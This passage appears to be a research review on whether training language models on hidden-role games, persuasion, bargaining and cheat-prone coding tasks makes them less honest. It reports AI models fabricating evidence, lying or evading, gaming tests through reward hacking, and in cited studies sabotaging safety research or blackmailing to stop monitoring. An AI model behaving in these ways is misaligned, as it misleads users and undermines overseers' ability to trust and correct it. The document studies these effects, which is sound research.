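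The attacker rewrote half of the requests and the defender answered all of them, so about a third of the model's turns in reinforcement learning were attempts to trick itself. Adding those turns made Qwen2.5-14B Instruct safer than defender-only training did. Even a large amount of practice in deceiving an opponent therefore does not have to make an assistant less safe.

The result is less reassuring about bluffing because the tests did not cover honesty. The closest test was TruthfulQA, which does not measure whether a model lies when lying would help. The 14-billion-parameter model's score on it barely changed, from 51.8% to 51.2%. The safety tests also placed the model in the defender's role, answering a user, whereas the attacker had worked under its own instructions, with rules for winning. The tests could therefore have missed a habit of deception tied to those instructions.

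Poker and the other reasoning games also have no equivalent of Self-RedTeam's defender, which practises giving good answers to users. That practice could have offset any harm from the attacks. A model whose only game data came from SPIRAL would have to get any such correction from the rest of its training mixture.

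## Training on hidden-role games and honesty outside the game

The self-play studies did not test honesty outside the game, but a November 2026 study by He et al., at Carnegie Mellon University and Fujitsu Research, did. It covered small Qwen3 models trained on Werewolf and two similar games. The researchers also placed one of these models in conversations with a simulated member of the public, where it had a reason to hide something. After the game training, it told fewer outright lies and gave more evasive answers. This appears to be the most direct evidence so far on whether practising deception in games makes an assistant less honest.

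### What the model trained on

The main model, Qwen3-4B, has 4 billion parameters and could already follow instructions. Besides Werewolf, it learned two games about secret words. In Undercover, four players share a word, such as "vacuum cleaner", while two others have a related word, such as "lawn mower", and try not to stand out. In Insider, one player knows the word and the rest work it out by asking yes-or-no questions. The group then votes on who knew it from the start.

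The 292 won games that the model first imitated came from three stronger players: GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model played a single seat. Frozen copies of the imitation-stage model, which no longer learned, played its teammates, and Gemma 3 27B played the opposing team. Apart from a penalty for unreadable moves, the reward depended only on which side won. For each starting deal, the researchers compared the result $R_i$ of each of the eight plays with the average:

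$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the eight results. If the model won six of the eight, each win would count 0.58 and each loss −1.73. If it won all eight, no play would be better than average and the deal would teach it nothing. A successful lie could therefore become more probable only if the model lost some other plays of the same deal.

The update also penalised the model for drifting from its imitation-stage version. Without that penalty, the SPIRAL and GameSmith models could in principle change more outside the game.

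The training made Qwen3-4B much better at the three games it practised. Its win rate against Gemma on those games rose from 33% at the start to 57% after imitation and 81% after 180 updates. On three other hidden-role games, which it had never practised, its win rate rose from 39% to 54%. After 60 more updates, its win rate rose to 86% on the trained games but fell to 45% on the others.

He and colleagues also tried self-play, with one model playing both teams. After 40 updates, the model won 69% of the games it was trained on against Gemma, an opponent it had never faced. Near update 90 it collapsed and wrote until it reached the length limit, even after a restart. Their honesty results therefore come from training against a fixed opponent.

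Self-play on Werewolf can avoid this failure. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play every part, and kept long conversations stable by assigning credit first to whole turns and then to the tokens within them. They report gains in persuasion, empathy and willingness to compromise, and some reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Those scores do not show whether the model became more or less honest with users.

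### More false accusations, fewer false statements

To see how the model deceived, He and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 label its speeches in all six games. The labeller knew every player's role but not which version of the model had spoken. On the hidden side, the rates changed as follows:

| Share of speeches on the hidden side | Before game training | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
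|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuses a player it knows to be innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| States a known falsehood (Undercover excluded) | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Tells a white lie, such as feigned agreement | 7% | 10% | 6% | 3% |

A plausible reason for the shift is that some lies are easier to check than others. When Anna claimed to be the Seer in the invented game, the real Seer could contradict her. If Anna had said only that Dev was behaving suspiciously, nobody could have proved her wrong. After 240 updates, a hidden player in one game called a loyal player's repeated attempts to join a mission "very suspicious".

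He and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning changed how the model deceived rather than how much. The form clearly changed, but the total amount of deception may also have risen. Between imitation and update 240, false accusations rose by 18 percentage points, while known falsehoods fell by 6 points and white lies by 7. These rates can't be added to get a total, because one speech can carry several labels. The figure for falsehoods also excludes Undercover, where the hidden players misdescribed their word in half of their speeches after 180 updates.

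The model's improvement at deceiving did not carry over to a new opponent. On the hidden side, its win rate against Gemma rose from 52% after imitation to 74% after 180 updates, but its win rate against Qwen3.8-27B stayed at 37.5%. On the majority side, where the task is to find the hidden players, its win rate against Qwen rose from 41% to 57%. Much of what the model learned about deception was apparently specific to Gemma. It may still have tried to deceive Qwen and failed, so the win rates don't show that the habit of deceiving was confined to games against Gemma.

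### Conversations with something to hide

He and colleagues tested behaviour outside games with scenarios from *AI-LieDar* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which contains 60 situations in which telling the truth would get in the way of a task. The model receives a role, a goal and a damaging fact that the other person does not know. It also receives a reason to hide the fact and a reason not to. In one scenario, it represents a public health department and has to win support for a flu vaccine. The damaging fact is that the vaccine does not work and causes serious heart problems in 5% of cases. A second model plays a member of the public, who asks directly about effectiveness and side effects.

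A judge then reads the whole conversation. It counts as truthful if the model reveals everything relevant, and as falsification if the model asserts something that contradicts what it knows. A partial lie lies between the two: the model leaves out the damaging fact or avoids the question. He and colleagues ran 290 conversations with each version of Qwen3-4B:

| Version of the model | Truthful | Partial lie | Falsification |
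|---|---|---|---|
| Before game training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 updates (51,840 games) | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 updates (69,120 games) | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Reinforcement learning clearly reduced falsification. On the same conversations, the rate after 240 updates was 15.9 percentage points lower than after imitation (95% interval 9.3 to 22.5). An increase in partial lies offset nearly all of this drop. The number of truthful conversations fell from 76 to 69, which is not a significant change, though a sample of this size could miss a real one. If the conversations were independent, the results would be compatible with anything from a fall of about nine percentage points in the truthful rate to a rise of about five.

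The number of truthful conversations rose from 45 before any game training to 69 after it. In this experiment, training only on hidden-role games, in which the hidden side often used deception, did not make the model less truthful overall. This is evidence against the simplest fear about such data, that a model rewarded for lying in games will lie more everywhere.

How good the result is depends on how one regards evasion. After game training, the model's rate of false statements halved, from 62% to 31%, but the share of conversations in which it either lied about the fact or hid it fell less, from 84.5% to 76.1%. A person who asks the health department about side effects and gets a vague answer still doesn't learn of the heart problems, though a vague answer may prompt another question where a flat denial would not.

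Models are also often evasive in games. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed 1,100 games of Among Us, in which a hidden impostor kills the other players one by one. The agents deceived mainly by being vague or indirect, and did so more under social pressure, but this rarely helped them win. Training on games may therefore have moved Qwen3-4B, a small model that lied clumsily, towards a more usual way of deceiving.

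### Other explanations for the change

The improvement after imitation may have little to do with games. Qwen3-4B was trained to imitate GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma, and it probably learned some of their general style as well as their moves. Its replies in the test became about half as long. It also became more likely to mention a product's faulty zip, whereas before training it had assured a customer that the product had no known issues. Training on the same three models' answers to ordinary questions might have had a similar effect, but He and colleagues report no such control.

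A natural explanation for the later fall in falsification is that the model had learned in the games to avoid claims that others could refute. Falsehoods did fall in both the games and the test conversations, but the timing does not match closely. Known falsehoods in games fell from 13% to 8% over the first 180 updates and by only one more percentage point afterwards. In the test conversations, more than half of the fall came in the last 60 updates.

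The model was also getting worse at unfamiliar games during those updates. By update 240, 8.7% of its actions in them were malformed, and one hidden player, asked to name a secret word, started talking about cheese. In the test conversations, the reinforcement-trained versions took no action on about 4% of their turns, compared with 0.1% after imitation training. A silent turn contains no false statement, but the judge might well count it as concealment. This could explain some of the 18-point increase in partial lies, though probably not all of it.

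AI-LieDar resembles the hidden side of Werewolf in that the model has a secret and gains if the other person believes something false. This makes it well suited to detecting conditional effects that ordinary questions miss, but it reveals little about honesty when there is no reason to lie. When Su and colleagues removed the reason to lie from the scenarios about personal gain, GPT-4o's truthful answers rose from 37.5% to 70%, and Llama 3 70B's from 7% to 52%. Testing the game-trained model with and without a reason to lie would show whether training had changed its general honesty or only its response to an incentive.

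The test also could not have detected a large drop in truthfulness, because Qwen3-4B was truthful in fewer than one conversation in six before training. In the original study, GPT-4o told outright lies in 6% of conversations and was truthful in 41%. The scores are not directly comparable, because He and colleagues used a different judge and a different model to play the human. Still, a model that starts out like GPT-4o tells few outright lies, so if training made it more evasive, most of the new evasions would have to replace truthful answers.

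The judging adds further uncertainty. The original judge agreed with the majority of three human readers in 85% of 120 conversations. Agreement was only 75% for scenarios about sparing someone's feelings. He et al. used GPT-6-Luna as the judge instead and did not repeat the human check. A consistent bias in the judge would affect comparisons between versions of one model less than it would affect the absolute rates. But training also changed the model's style, and a judge might treat a short evasive answer differently from a long one.

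The experiment tells us little about how the amount of game data affects honesty. Games were the only training data, so it didn't test what happens when they are mixed with other data. The 180- and 240-update versions differ in both the number of games and how far the model had begun to deteriorate, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of more games. The published honesty results also come from one main training run of one 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B. He and colleagues repeated the game training on models of 1.7 and 32 billion parameters and ran ten lighter versions of it on Qwen3-4B, but didn't report AI-LieDar results for any of these. We don't know whether a larger assistant, or even a second run of the same one, would change in the same way.

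### Players who lie for the honest side

Training can also teach innocent players to deceive. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a text version of Among Us. Innocent crewmates carry out tasks in a set of rooms while one impostor tries to kill them. When a player finds a body, the survivors talk and then vote someone out.

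The researchers wanted crewmates to say useful things, so they rewarded each message by its effect on the others. Before and after a message, they recorded the probability $p_k$ that each living crewmate $k$ would vote for the real impostor. The reward was the change in the sum:

$$r = \sum_k p_k^{\text{after}} - \sum_k p_k^{\text{before}}.$$

If a message raised three crewmates' beliefs from 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6, the speaker would earn the total increase of 0.7, whether the evidence in the message was true or invented.

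Crewmates trained with this reward and separately trained to identify the impostor won about twice as often as those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. They also sometimes made up evidence to get the right player voted out. Sarkar and colleagues consider this potentially dangerous outside the game, but they could not tell whether it was a lasting effect of the method or came from a small model's poor recall. They did not test the model's honesty elsewhere.

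Impostors received the opposite reward, for moving votes away from themselves. They learned to talk like crewmates and to answer accusations by accusing someone else, much like the hidden players in He and colleagues' study. Crewmates who had seen nothing often went along with the impostor's accusation.

A developer therefore can't assume that turns from the innocent side are honest examples. To run the comparison suggested earlier, between a model trained on deceptive play and a twin trained on honest play, the developer would need to check each speech as well as each role. But innocent players don't always learn to invent things. In He and colleagues' study, villagers rewarded only for winning became more open. After reinforcement learning, Seers revealed what they had learned at night in 63% of speeches, up from 35%.

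### Rewarding the deception itself

Winning a game is weak evidence that any particular lie helped, because many other things affect the result. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (October 2026) describes models trained only on wins and losses in six hidden-role and hidden-information games. The results were erratic. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and ended at about 0.38. He et al. got much steadier results with the same kind of reward, possibly because they first trained their model to imitate good play and then compared eight plays of each deal.

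The researchers next rewarded one kind of deception directly. In One Night Werewolf, a short version of the game, the Minion knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the Werewolf escapes. They trained each of five models to play the Minion, choose an innocent player as a target and talk the others into voting for that player. All five improved. DeepSeek-7B improved the most: the rate at which votes hit the chosen target rose by 28.7%, and the Werewolf side's win rate rose by 48.0%. For Qwen3-4B, the increases were only 2.1% and 4.1%.

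Two datasets with the same number of Werewolf games could therefore train deception to very different degrees, depending on what was rewarded. A developer can also reward a skill from these games without rewarding lies. In the same study, models learned to infer hidden roles from a transcript, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at telling good players from evil ones in Avalon rose from 55% to 78%. The main experiments on complete games then trained only the good side. The resulting Werewolf player won between 72% and 96% of its games against nine models, so useful social reasoning can transfer to new opponents without practice on the hidden side.

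The study warns that a model trained to influence others could use the skill to deceive or exploit people. But all its measurements come from games, so it provides no evidence on whether the Minion training affected conversations with users.

### Deception without added game training

A model may deceive in a game without having learned to do so from games. *Four Bridges* tested eight frontier models as their developers had released them. In its game, four agents each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, and entering the fourth loses a point. An agent alone in a room with food gets two points, two agents get one point each, and three or more get nothing. Only one agent knows which room to avoid.

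The average deception rate of 73% includes agents that only kept quiet. Claude Opus 5 suggested the dangerous room to another player in 90% of its games, while Grok 4.6 mostly said nothing or accepted a plan that sent someone there. Deception seems to have helped the agents little, since the informed agent got a food room to itself in 91% of all games and that rate varied little with how honestly it behaved.

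The prompt encouraged secrecy somewhat by telling agents to maximise their scores and telling the informed agent that its knowledge was secret. When the researchers told everyone that one player knew the dangerous room, without saying who, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, including from 90% to 0% in GPT-5.6 Sol. But false statements about the rooms or about what the agent knew rose from one game in 392 to 42. In 39 of those 42 games, the informed agent denied having the information when asked. Qwen3-4B had moved from false statements towards evasion during training, while some of these models moved from evasion towards false statements after a change to the prompt, so the form a model's deception takes is a poor guide to how much it has learned to deceive.

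*Four Bridges* also gives indirect evidence that behaviour can carry over between conversations and games. In one experiment, Qwen3.6-27B deceived in 86% of games before it was trained to prefer honest answers in other settings, and in 6% afterwards. If honesty training can affect play in a game it never included, it is at least plausible that training on a game can affect honesty outside it. But the honesty training was meant to work broadly and explicitly favoured honest answers, whereas a reward for winning at Werewolf applies only to the game.

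## Training to persuade and to bargain

An assistant is more likely to negotiate a price or write a sales pitch than to play Werewolf. Researchers have trained models on such tasks with rewards that, as in games, depend almost entirely on the outcome, and have measured how the models' honesty changed. How much these results matter for an assistant depends on how much each test differed from the training. The most similar test is the same task with new cases, such as a new trial for a model trained as a prosecutor. A different contest, where the model again has somebody to win over, is less similar. Ordinary assistance, where a user wants a correct answer and the model gains nothing by misleading anyone, is the least similar. The AI-LieDar conversations, which always gave the model something to hide, are closer to a different contest than to ordinary assistance.

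### Prosecutors that invented evidence

In October 2026, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, described Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters that they had trained as prosecutors. The cases came from London's Old Bailey, a criminal court, and dated from 1674 to 1913. The researchers trained on 1,121 trials and kept 100 for testing. The prosecutor received a list of the evidence and had three rounds to persuade a juror to convict. The juror was another language model, which could not see the list and did not learn. After each round it reported its probability of convicting, $\mu_t$. The prosecutor's reward was

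$$r = (\mu_3 - \mu_0) + 0.1\,r_f,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's initial belief and $r_f$ is a score for using the required format. A neutral juror started at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1. The prompt told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented, but the reward did not depend on honesty.

With the stubborn juror, 100 updates raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. The largest possible shift was 0.9, so the juror ended up almost certain of guilt in nearly every case, however good the evidence was. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. A claim counted as fabricated if it introduced a specific fact, such as a named witness or a document, that was not in the evidence. For example, in a trial over a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the smaller model cited surveillance video from a pub.

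Training against a more sceptical juror led to more fabrication. The smaller model fabricated something in 73% of games after training against the neutral juror, and in nearly all games after training against the stubborn one.

Wei and colleagues also tested the models on two contests that were not in their training. In one, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house. In the other, a nutritionist tries to persuade a patient to adopt ways of having more energy, some of which do not work. Fabrications rose substantially in both, and more than doubled for the larger model, so a habit learned in one contest can carry over to another. But both tests still involved persuasion, and Wei and colleagues did not test ordinary assistance. The nutrition test also had only 28 cases, all built from the same five claims.

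### Why inventing evidence paid

To see what the reward favoured, the researchers had a judge model look for 42 persuasion strategies in 8,800 games. They classed 31 of these as acceptable and 11 as misaligned. A simple correlation between strategies and success would be misleading, because some trials have stronger evidence and some prompts produce better arguments. They therefore adjusted both the juror's final belief $y_i$ in game $i$ and the indicator $x_{i,k}$, which is 1 if the game used strategy $k$:

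$$\tilde y_i = y_i - \alpha_{c(i)} - \beta_{g(i)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average effect of the prompt and model, and $\beta$ is the average effect of the case. They adjusted $x_{i,k}$ in the same way and then correlated the two results.

The strategies most strongly associated with a larger shift included distorting real evidence, inventing evidence and telling the juror what to believe. Logical argument was also associated with a larger shift, so honest persuasion could work too, but the reward did not favour it.

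The experiment also made it unusually safe for the prosecutor to invent evidence, because the juror's instructions stated that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, and nobody spoke for the defence. Werewolf players can contradict one another, which may be why the model trained by He and colleagues came to state fewer known falsehoods. If so, developers choosing games should check whether opponents can detect and punish false statements, as well as whether the rules allow them.

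A simulated juror may also be easier to fool with invented documents than a person would be. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports that language models' judgements of whether an argument would change someone's mind agreed only slightly with whether it changed real people's minds. The models gave more weight to signs of credibility and less to novelty and emotional engagement.

### Lying or failing to notice

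A fabricated claim is a lie only if the model can tell that it is false. Wei and colleagues collected 100 fabricated claims from each of three stages of training, then asked the model at each stage whether the claims were true. In one version, they showed it the case and the evidence. In the other, they replayed the trial until just before the fabrication and had the judge interrupt with the question.

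The models recognised some fabrications and accepted others, so the researchers conclude that both lying and failing to notice contributed. Claims invented later in training were easier to recognise, but later versions of the model were worse at recognising any given set of claims. Errors were more common in the middle of a trial.

These tests can't fully separate the two explanations. A prosecutor that confirms a false claim mid-trial may be keeping up a lie. Also, every claim in the test was false, so a model that had just become more likely to answer "true" would seem worse at recognising fabrications.

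In another experiment, the researchers also trained the model on labelled true and false claims until it recognised fabrications almost perfectly. It still used about as many misaligned strategies per game as before, so failing to notice fabrications was probably not the main cause of the misconduct.

### Remedies for dishonest persuasion

The researchers tried listing the permitted and forbidden strategies in the prompt, training the model to imitate honest games first, and penalising misaligned strategies directly:

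| Remedy | When measured | Change in misaligned strategies, 4B model | Change, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of strategies in the prompt | Before reinforcement learning | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| List, then imitating the model's own honest games | Before reinforcement learning | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| List, then imitating honest games by GPT-5.4-mini | Before reinforcement learning | −45.1% | −16.4% |
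| List and penalty | After 200 updates | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| List, GPT-5.4-mini's games and penalty | After 200 updates | −72.1% | −60.5% |

Without the penalty, the improvement faded as reinforcement learning continued. The model sometimes noted in its reasoning which strategies were forbidden, then used them in its argument to the juror. A developer who adds honest examples before game training therefore can't assume that the examples' effect will last through that training.

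The penalty subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy that appeared in a game. Three such strategies would cancel the gain from persuading the stubborn juror completely. With the list and penalty alone, the shift in belief grew by only about 27% for the smaller model, compared with roughly 76% under the original reward, and by about 26% for the larger model, compared with roughly 132%. Starting from GPT-5.4-mini's games raised the gains under the penalty to 31% for the smaller model and 48.5% for the larger.

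The penalty reduced coercive strategies more than distortions of fact, possibly because it counted each strategy only once per game. Inventing one witness incurred a penalty of 0.3, and inventing more in the same game did not increase it.

A single model acted as juror, enforced the penalty and measured the result, so the prosecutor might have learned to exploit its blind spots. However, human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on 30 games, including games played by penalised models. The penalty also reduced misaligned strategies in the house-selling and nutrition tests, so the benefits of penalising dishonesty, like the harm from ignoring it, can evidently spread to other contests.

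### Bargaining harder and less honestly

Negotiation has a natural reward in money. In May 2026, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had models haggle over goods such as rice and soap. The buyer has a maximum price $v_B$ and the seller a lower minimum price $v_S$, so a deal can always benefit both. Each round, both sides send a message and an offer. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint $p$. Their rewards are

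$$U_B = \frac{v_B - p}{v_B - v_S}, \qquad U_S = \frac{p - v_S}{v_B - v_S},$$

or zero for both if they never agree. Once a deal is certain, the game is zero-sum, because the two rewards add up to 1. But a failed deal costs both sides.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B in one role at a time against an untrained version in the other, using two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and CISPO. GPT-5.2 rated honesty from 0, for an outright lie, to 4. A score of 2 meant withholding information without misleading the other side. In the training condition, where the model being trained knew the other side's limit but not the reverse, the changes were:

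| Role trained | Algorithm | Change in price, as a share of $v_B - v_S$ | Change in that role's honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |

The seller trained with CISPO sold at an average price slightly above the buyer's maximum, so the untrained buyer would have done better not to buy. Honesty also fell when neither side knew the other's limit, a condition that was not part of the single-role training. This was still the same task with different information, and the researchers did not test other contests or ordinary assistance.

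The honesty scores partly measure hard bargaining as well as false statements. In one printed example, a model trained in both roles played a salt seller. It opened by proposing to discuss a "mutually agreeable deal" and asked for $7.00, when the buyer's limit was $6.17. They agreed on $6.50. The judge gave the seller 0 for honesty, though its opening message contained nothing clearly false. Miceli-Barone and colleagues note that the language stayed bland while the offers became aggressive.

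Misleading claims were also common without this training. Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba had average honesty scores between 1.11 and about 1.36. The reward strengthened a tendency models already had when bargaining.

In a third set-up, one model learned both roles through self-play. Prices mostly moved in the seller's favour instead of settling at an even split, and when neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO. The model also closed fewer deals with itself than before training. The main text puts the loss at up to 0.14 of the available gain, but in the detailed results that figure is for a trained seller facing an untrained buyer, and the loss was about 0.08 when the trained model played both roles.

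### Competing for customers, voters and likes

An influential earlier experiment, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, October 2025), is less convincing than its headline figures suggest. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. One method trained the model to imitate the winning version and the reasoning behind it. The other also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Both methods used 1,024 items per task, and the model was instructed to stay faithful to its source.

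El and Zou report 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The first figure in each pair is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%. The absolute rates of deception are small:

| Task and model | Method | Win rate against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before | After |
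|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Winners only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama | Winners and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Social media, Qwen | Winners and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | Winners and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The sales claim combines the win rate from one method with the deception figure from the other. The 14% rise in deception is about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024. El and Zou had a judge score the pitches three times, and in two of those runs the trained and untrained models had the same rate. This is too little evidence to conclude that training made the sales pitches more deceptive.

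The social media result for Qwen is much stronger. About 32 more posts in 1,024 contained disinformation after the training, and the rates were similar in all three runs. "Disinformation" here meant a number or statistic that the source did not contain. In one example, the model changed a death toll of at least 78 to 80. But Llama invented fewer figures after the same training.

El and Zou also repeated the experiments with an audience described by demographics instead of short biographies. Across models, methods and kinds of misconduct, misconduct rose in 18 of 20 comparisons with the biographical audience and 13 of 20 with the demographic one. Populist language rose every time, but encouragement of unsafe behaviour mostly fell. El and Zou still kept the original headline figures in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

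When the persuasive gain was tested on people, they preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. This partly answers the concern that simulated customers are unrealistic, but it doesn't show that false claims won anyone over. The misconduct tests used new products, candidates and stories, but they only tested the model on the task it had been trained on.

### Learning selfishness and cooperation

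In games known as social dilemmas, both players do worse if both act selfishly than if both cooperate. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained models on three of these games in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (November 2025). The simplest was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing.

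A second game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Two players divide ten coins over several rounds. In each round, the players are each privately dealt rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands determine who values a coin at 10 points and who at 1. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If the player who values the coins more takes them all, the pair earns 100 points, or 50 each on average. If both ask for everything, they split the coins evenly and average 27.5 points each.

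Ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded each player only for its own points made Qwen, Llama and Gemma models play selfishly in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, the models told each other their hands honestly and then asked for all the coins. Training on a competitive game can therefore make a model greedier without making it lie more.

The same method did produce lies against a different opponent. The researchers trained a Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, which did not learn and used little reasoning. After about 50 updates, the Qwen model began to exploit it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and asked for fewer coins. In self-play, such a lie would gain little once the other side asked for everything regardless. The opponent, as well as the rules, therefore affects what a model learns from a game. A model may gain more by lying to a gullible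 opponent that never learns, like the juror in the Old Bailey trials.

Rewarding each player for the pair's combined score restored cooperation, and the models averaged 49.9 points in Trust-and-Split. But these models were easy to exploit. Against a selfish model they earned 17.5 points, while the selfish model earned 50.6.

A method called Advantage Alignment worked better against selfish players. Let $A_t^1$ and $A_t^2$ be how much better than average the model and its partner do from round $t$ onward. Ordinary reinforcement learning weights the model's turn by $A_t^1$. Advantage Alignment uses

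$$A_t^1 + \beta\gamma\,A_t^2\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k^1,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term and $\gamma$, which is below 1, gives recent rounds more weight. If the model has been doing well, the sum is positive, and training also favours actions that help the partner. If it has been doing badly, the sum is negative, and training favours actions that hurt the partner. The result resembles tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

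The resulting Qwen models averaged 41.6 points with one another in Trust-and-Split, and 26.2 against selfish opponents, which earned 30.0. A new model trained to beat them learned to cooperate instead. But two of the eight training runs ended in selfish play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down into malformed output. The tests used new opponents but only the games from training, so they don't show whether the selfishness or the cooperation would carry over to other games or to ordinary assistance.

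## Rewarded cheating compared with imitated wrongdoing

The thresholds for harmful data come almost entirely from models that imitated bad examples, whereas self-play mostly rewards a model for the results of its own moves. The best-studied misconduct that models learn from reward is cheating on coding tasks. A program tests the model's code, much as a game engine decides who won, and the model finds a way to pass the tests without solving the problem. Experiments on this kind of cheating are the best available evidence on whether the same amount of bad behaviour has the same effect when a model learns it from reward rather than imitation.

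### The same misconduct, imitated and rewarded

Wang and colleagues studied both imitated and rewarded cheating. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 written examples of cheating. They also tested a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that had been trained by reinforcement learning, with a grader too weak to detect cheating, until it cheated in about 80% of attempts. For comparison, they used a GPT-4o trained on honest solutions and an o3-mini trained with a stricter grader.

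All four models scored 0% on the 44 standard questions, so the researchers looked for subtler misconduct:

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, imitated honest work | GPT-4o, imitated cheating | o3-mini, strict grader | o3-mini, rewarded cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently answers questions that need tools it doesn't have | 6.6% | 17.8% | 17.3% | 27.1% |
| Removes safety checks that get in the way of its goal | 22.9% | 45.7% | 10.4% | 32.8% |
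| Invents facts about events after its training data ends | 4.3% | 8.3% | 63.4% | 65.8% |

On the first two tests, the gaps between cheating and honest models are almost the same size for imitation as for reward. This is partly a coincidence, since the models differ and GPT-4o cheated in only 12.4% of cases on a separate coding test. Part of o3-mini's gap also comes from the strict grader, under which both rates fell during training. Still, cheating for reward evidently can make a model more deceptive in other situations, and the standard questions don't always detect this.

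Reward can also cause the more obvious kind of misalignment. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for insecure code or for inaccurate advice on health, law or cars, and it began to give malicious answers to the standard questions. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. Safety training made no such difference when GPT-4o imitated bad answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own outputs. If so, self-play should change a well-trained assistant less than it changes a model with no safety training.

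### Cheating with and without broader misalignment

The most worrying results come from Anthropic, where Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on production coding tasks that allowed cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts that the models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people and reasoned about harmful goals. Safety training on ordinary conversations then removed the misalignment from conversations, but Dubiński and colleagues report that up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

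Jose and Stastny reproduced the broad effect in Llama 3.3 70B with only 103 coding problems and 24 updates. They made the tests incorrect, so honest work would normally fail. Their misalignment score averaged ten measures, including whether the model would blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for a legal violation. The score rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

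Other open models have given less consistent results:

| Models | Information about cheating before or during training | Tasks | Behaviour outside those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | Synthetic documents or hints in the prompt | Production coding tasks | Broad misalignment |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Hints in the prompt | 103 problems with incorrect tests | Broad misalignment |
| Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Synthetic documents, hints or both | Programming contest problems | Misalignment in some runs, mostly on a few tests |
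| Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B | None | Many kinds of coding task | More cheating on some new tasks, almost no broader misalignment |

One possible explanation is that documents and hints present cheating as a single recognisable kind of behaviour, which the model already associates with bad character. A model that discovers each trick on its own may learn only a collection of tricks. But the models, tasks and training methods also differed, so the table can't establish this.

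The open experiments don't establish what share of tasks must reward cheating before an assistant's behaviour changes. They used tasks where cheating could be rewarded, and usually compared them with a control set where it could not. This compares a share of 100% with a share of zero, but a mixture of games and ordinary tasks would fall somewhere in between.

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues tested the effect of variety more directly, but they trained the model to imitate cheating instead of rewarding it for cheating. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 1,073 harmless examples of cheating across 35 tasks, such as writing a poor answer that scored well on the user's stated measure. They removed examples in which the assistant lied or gave dangerous advice. The model still became broadly misaligned, though it usually misbehaved less often than models trained on insecure code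 or bad medical advice. Training on coding examples alone did not have this effect, but training on a wide variety of tasks did, even when the researchers heavily diluted the cheating with honest examples.

Taylor and colleagues took this as some evidence that reinforcement learning on coding tasks might avoid broad misalignment. The later result with Llama counts against that, since coding tasks alone were enough to produce it. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B learned a wider range of tricks but showed less misalignment, so a larger variety of rewarded misconduct is not always worse. The result from imitation is still a reason to be careful about rewarding deception in many different settings.

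### Why a share of transcripts is not a share of learning

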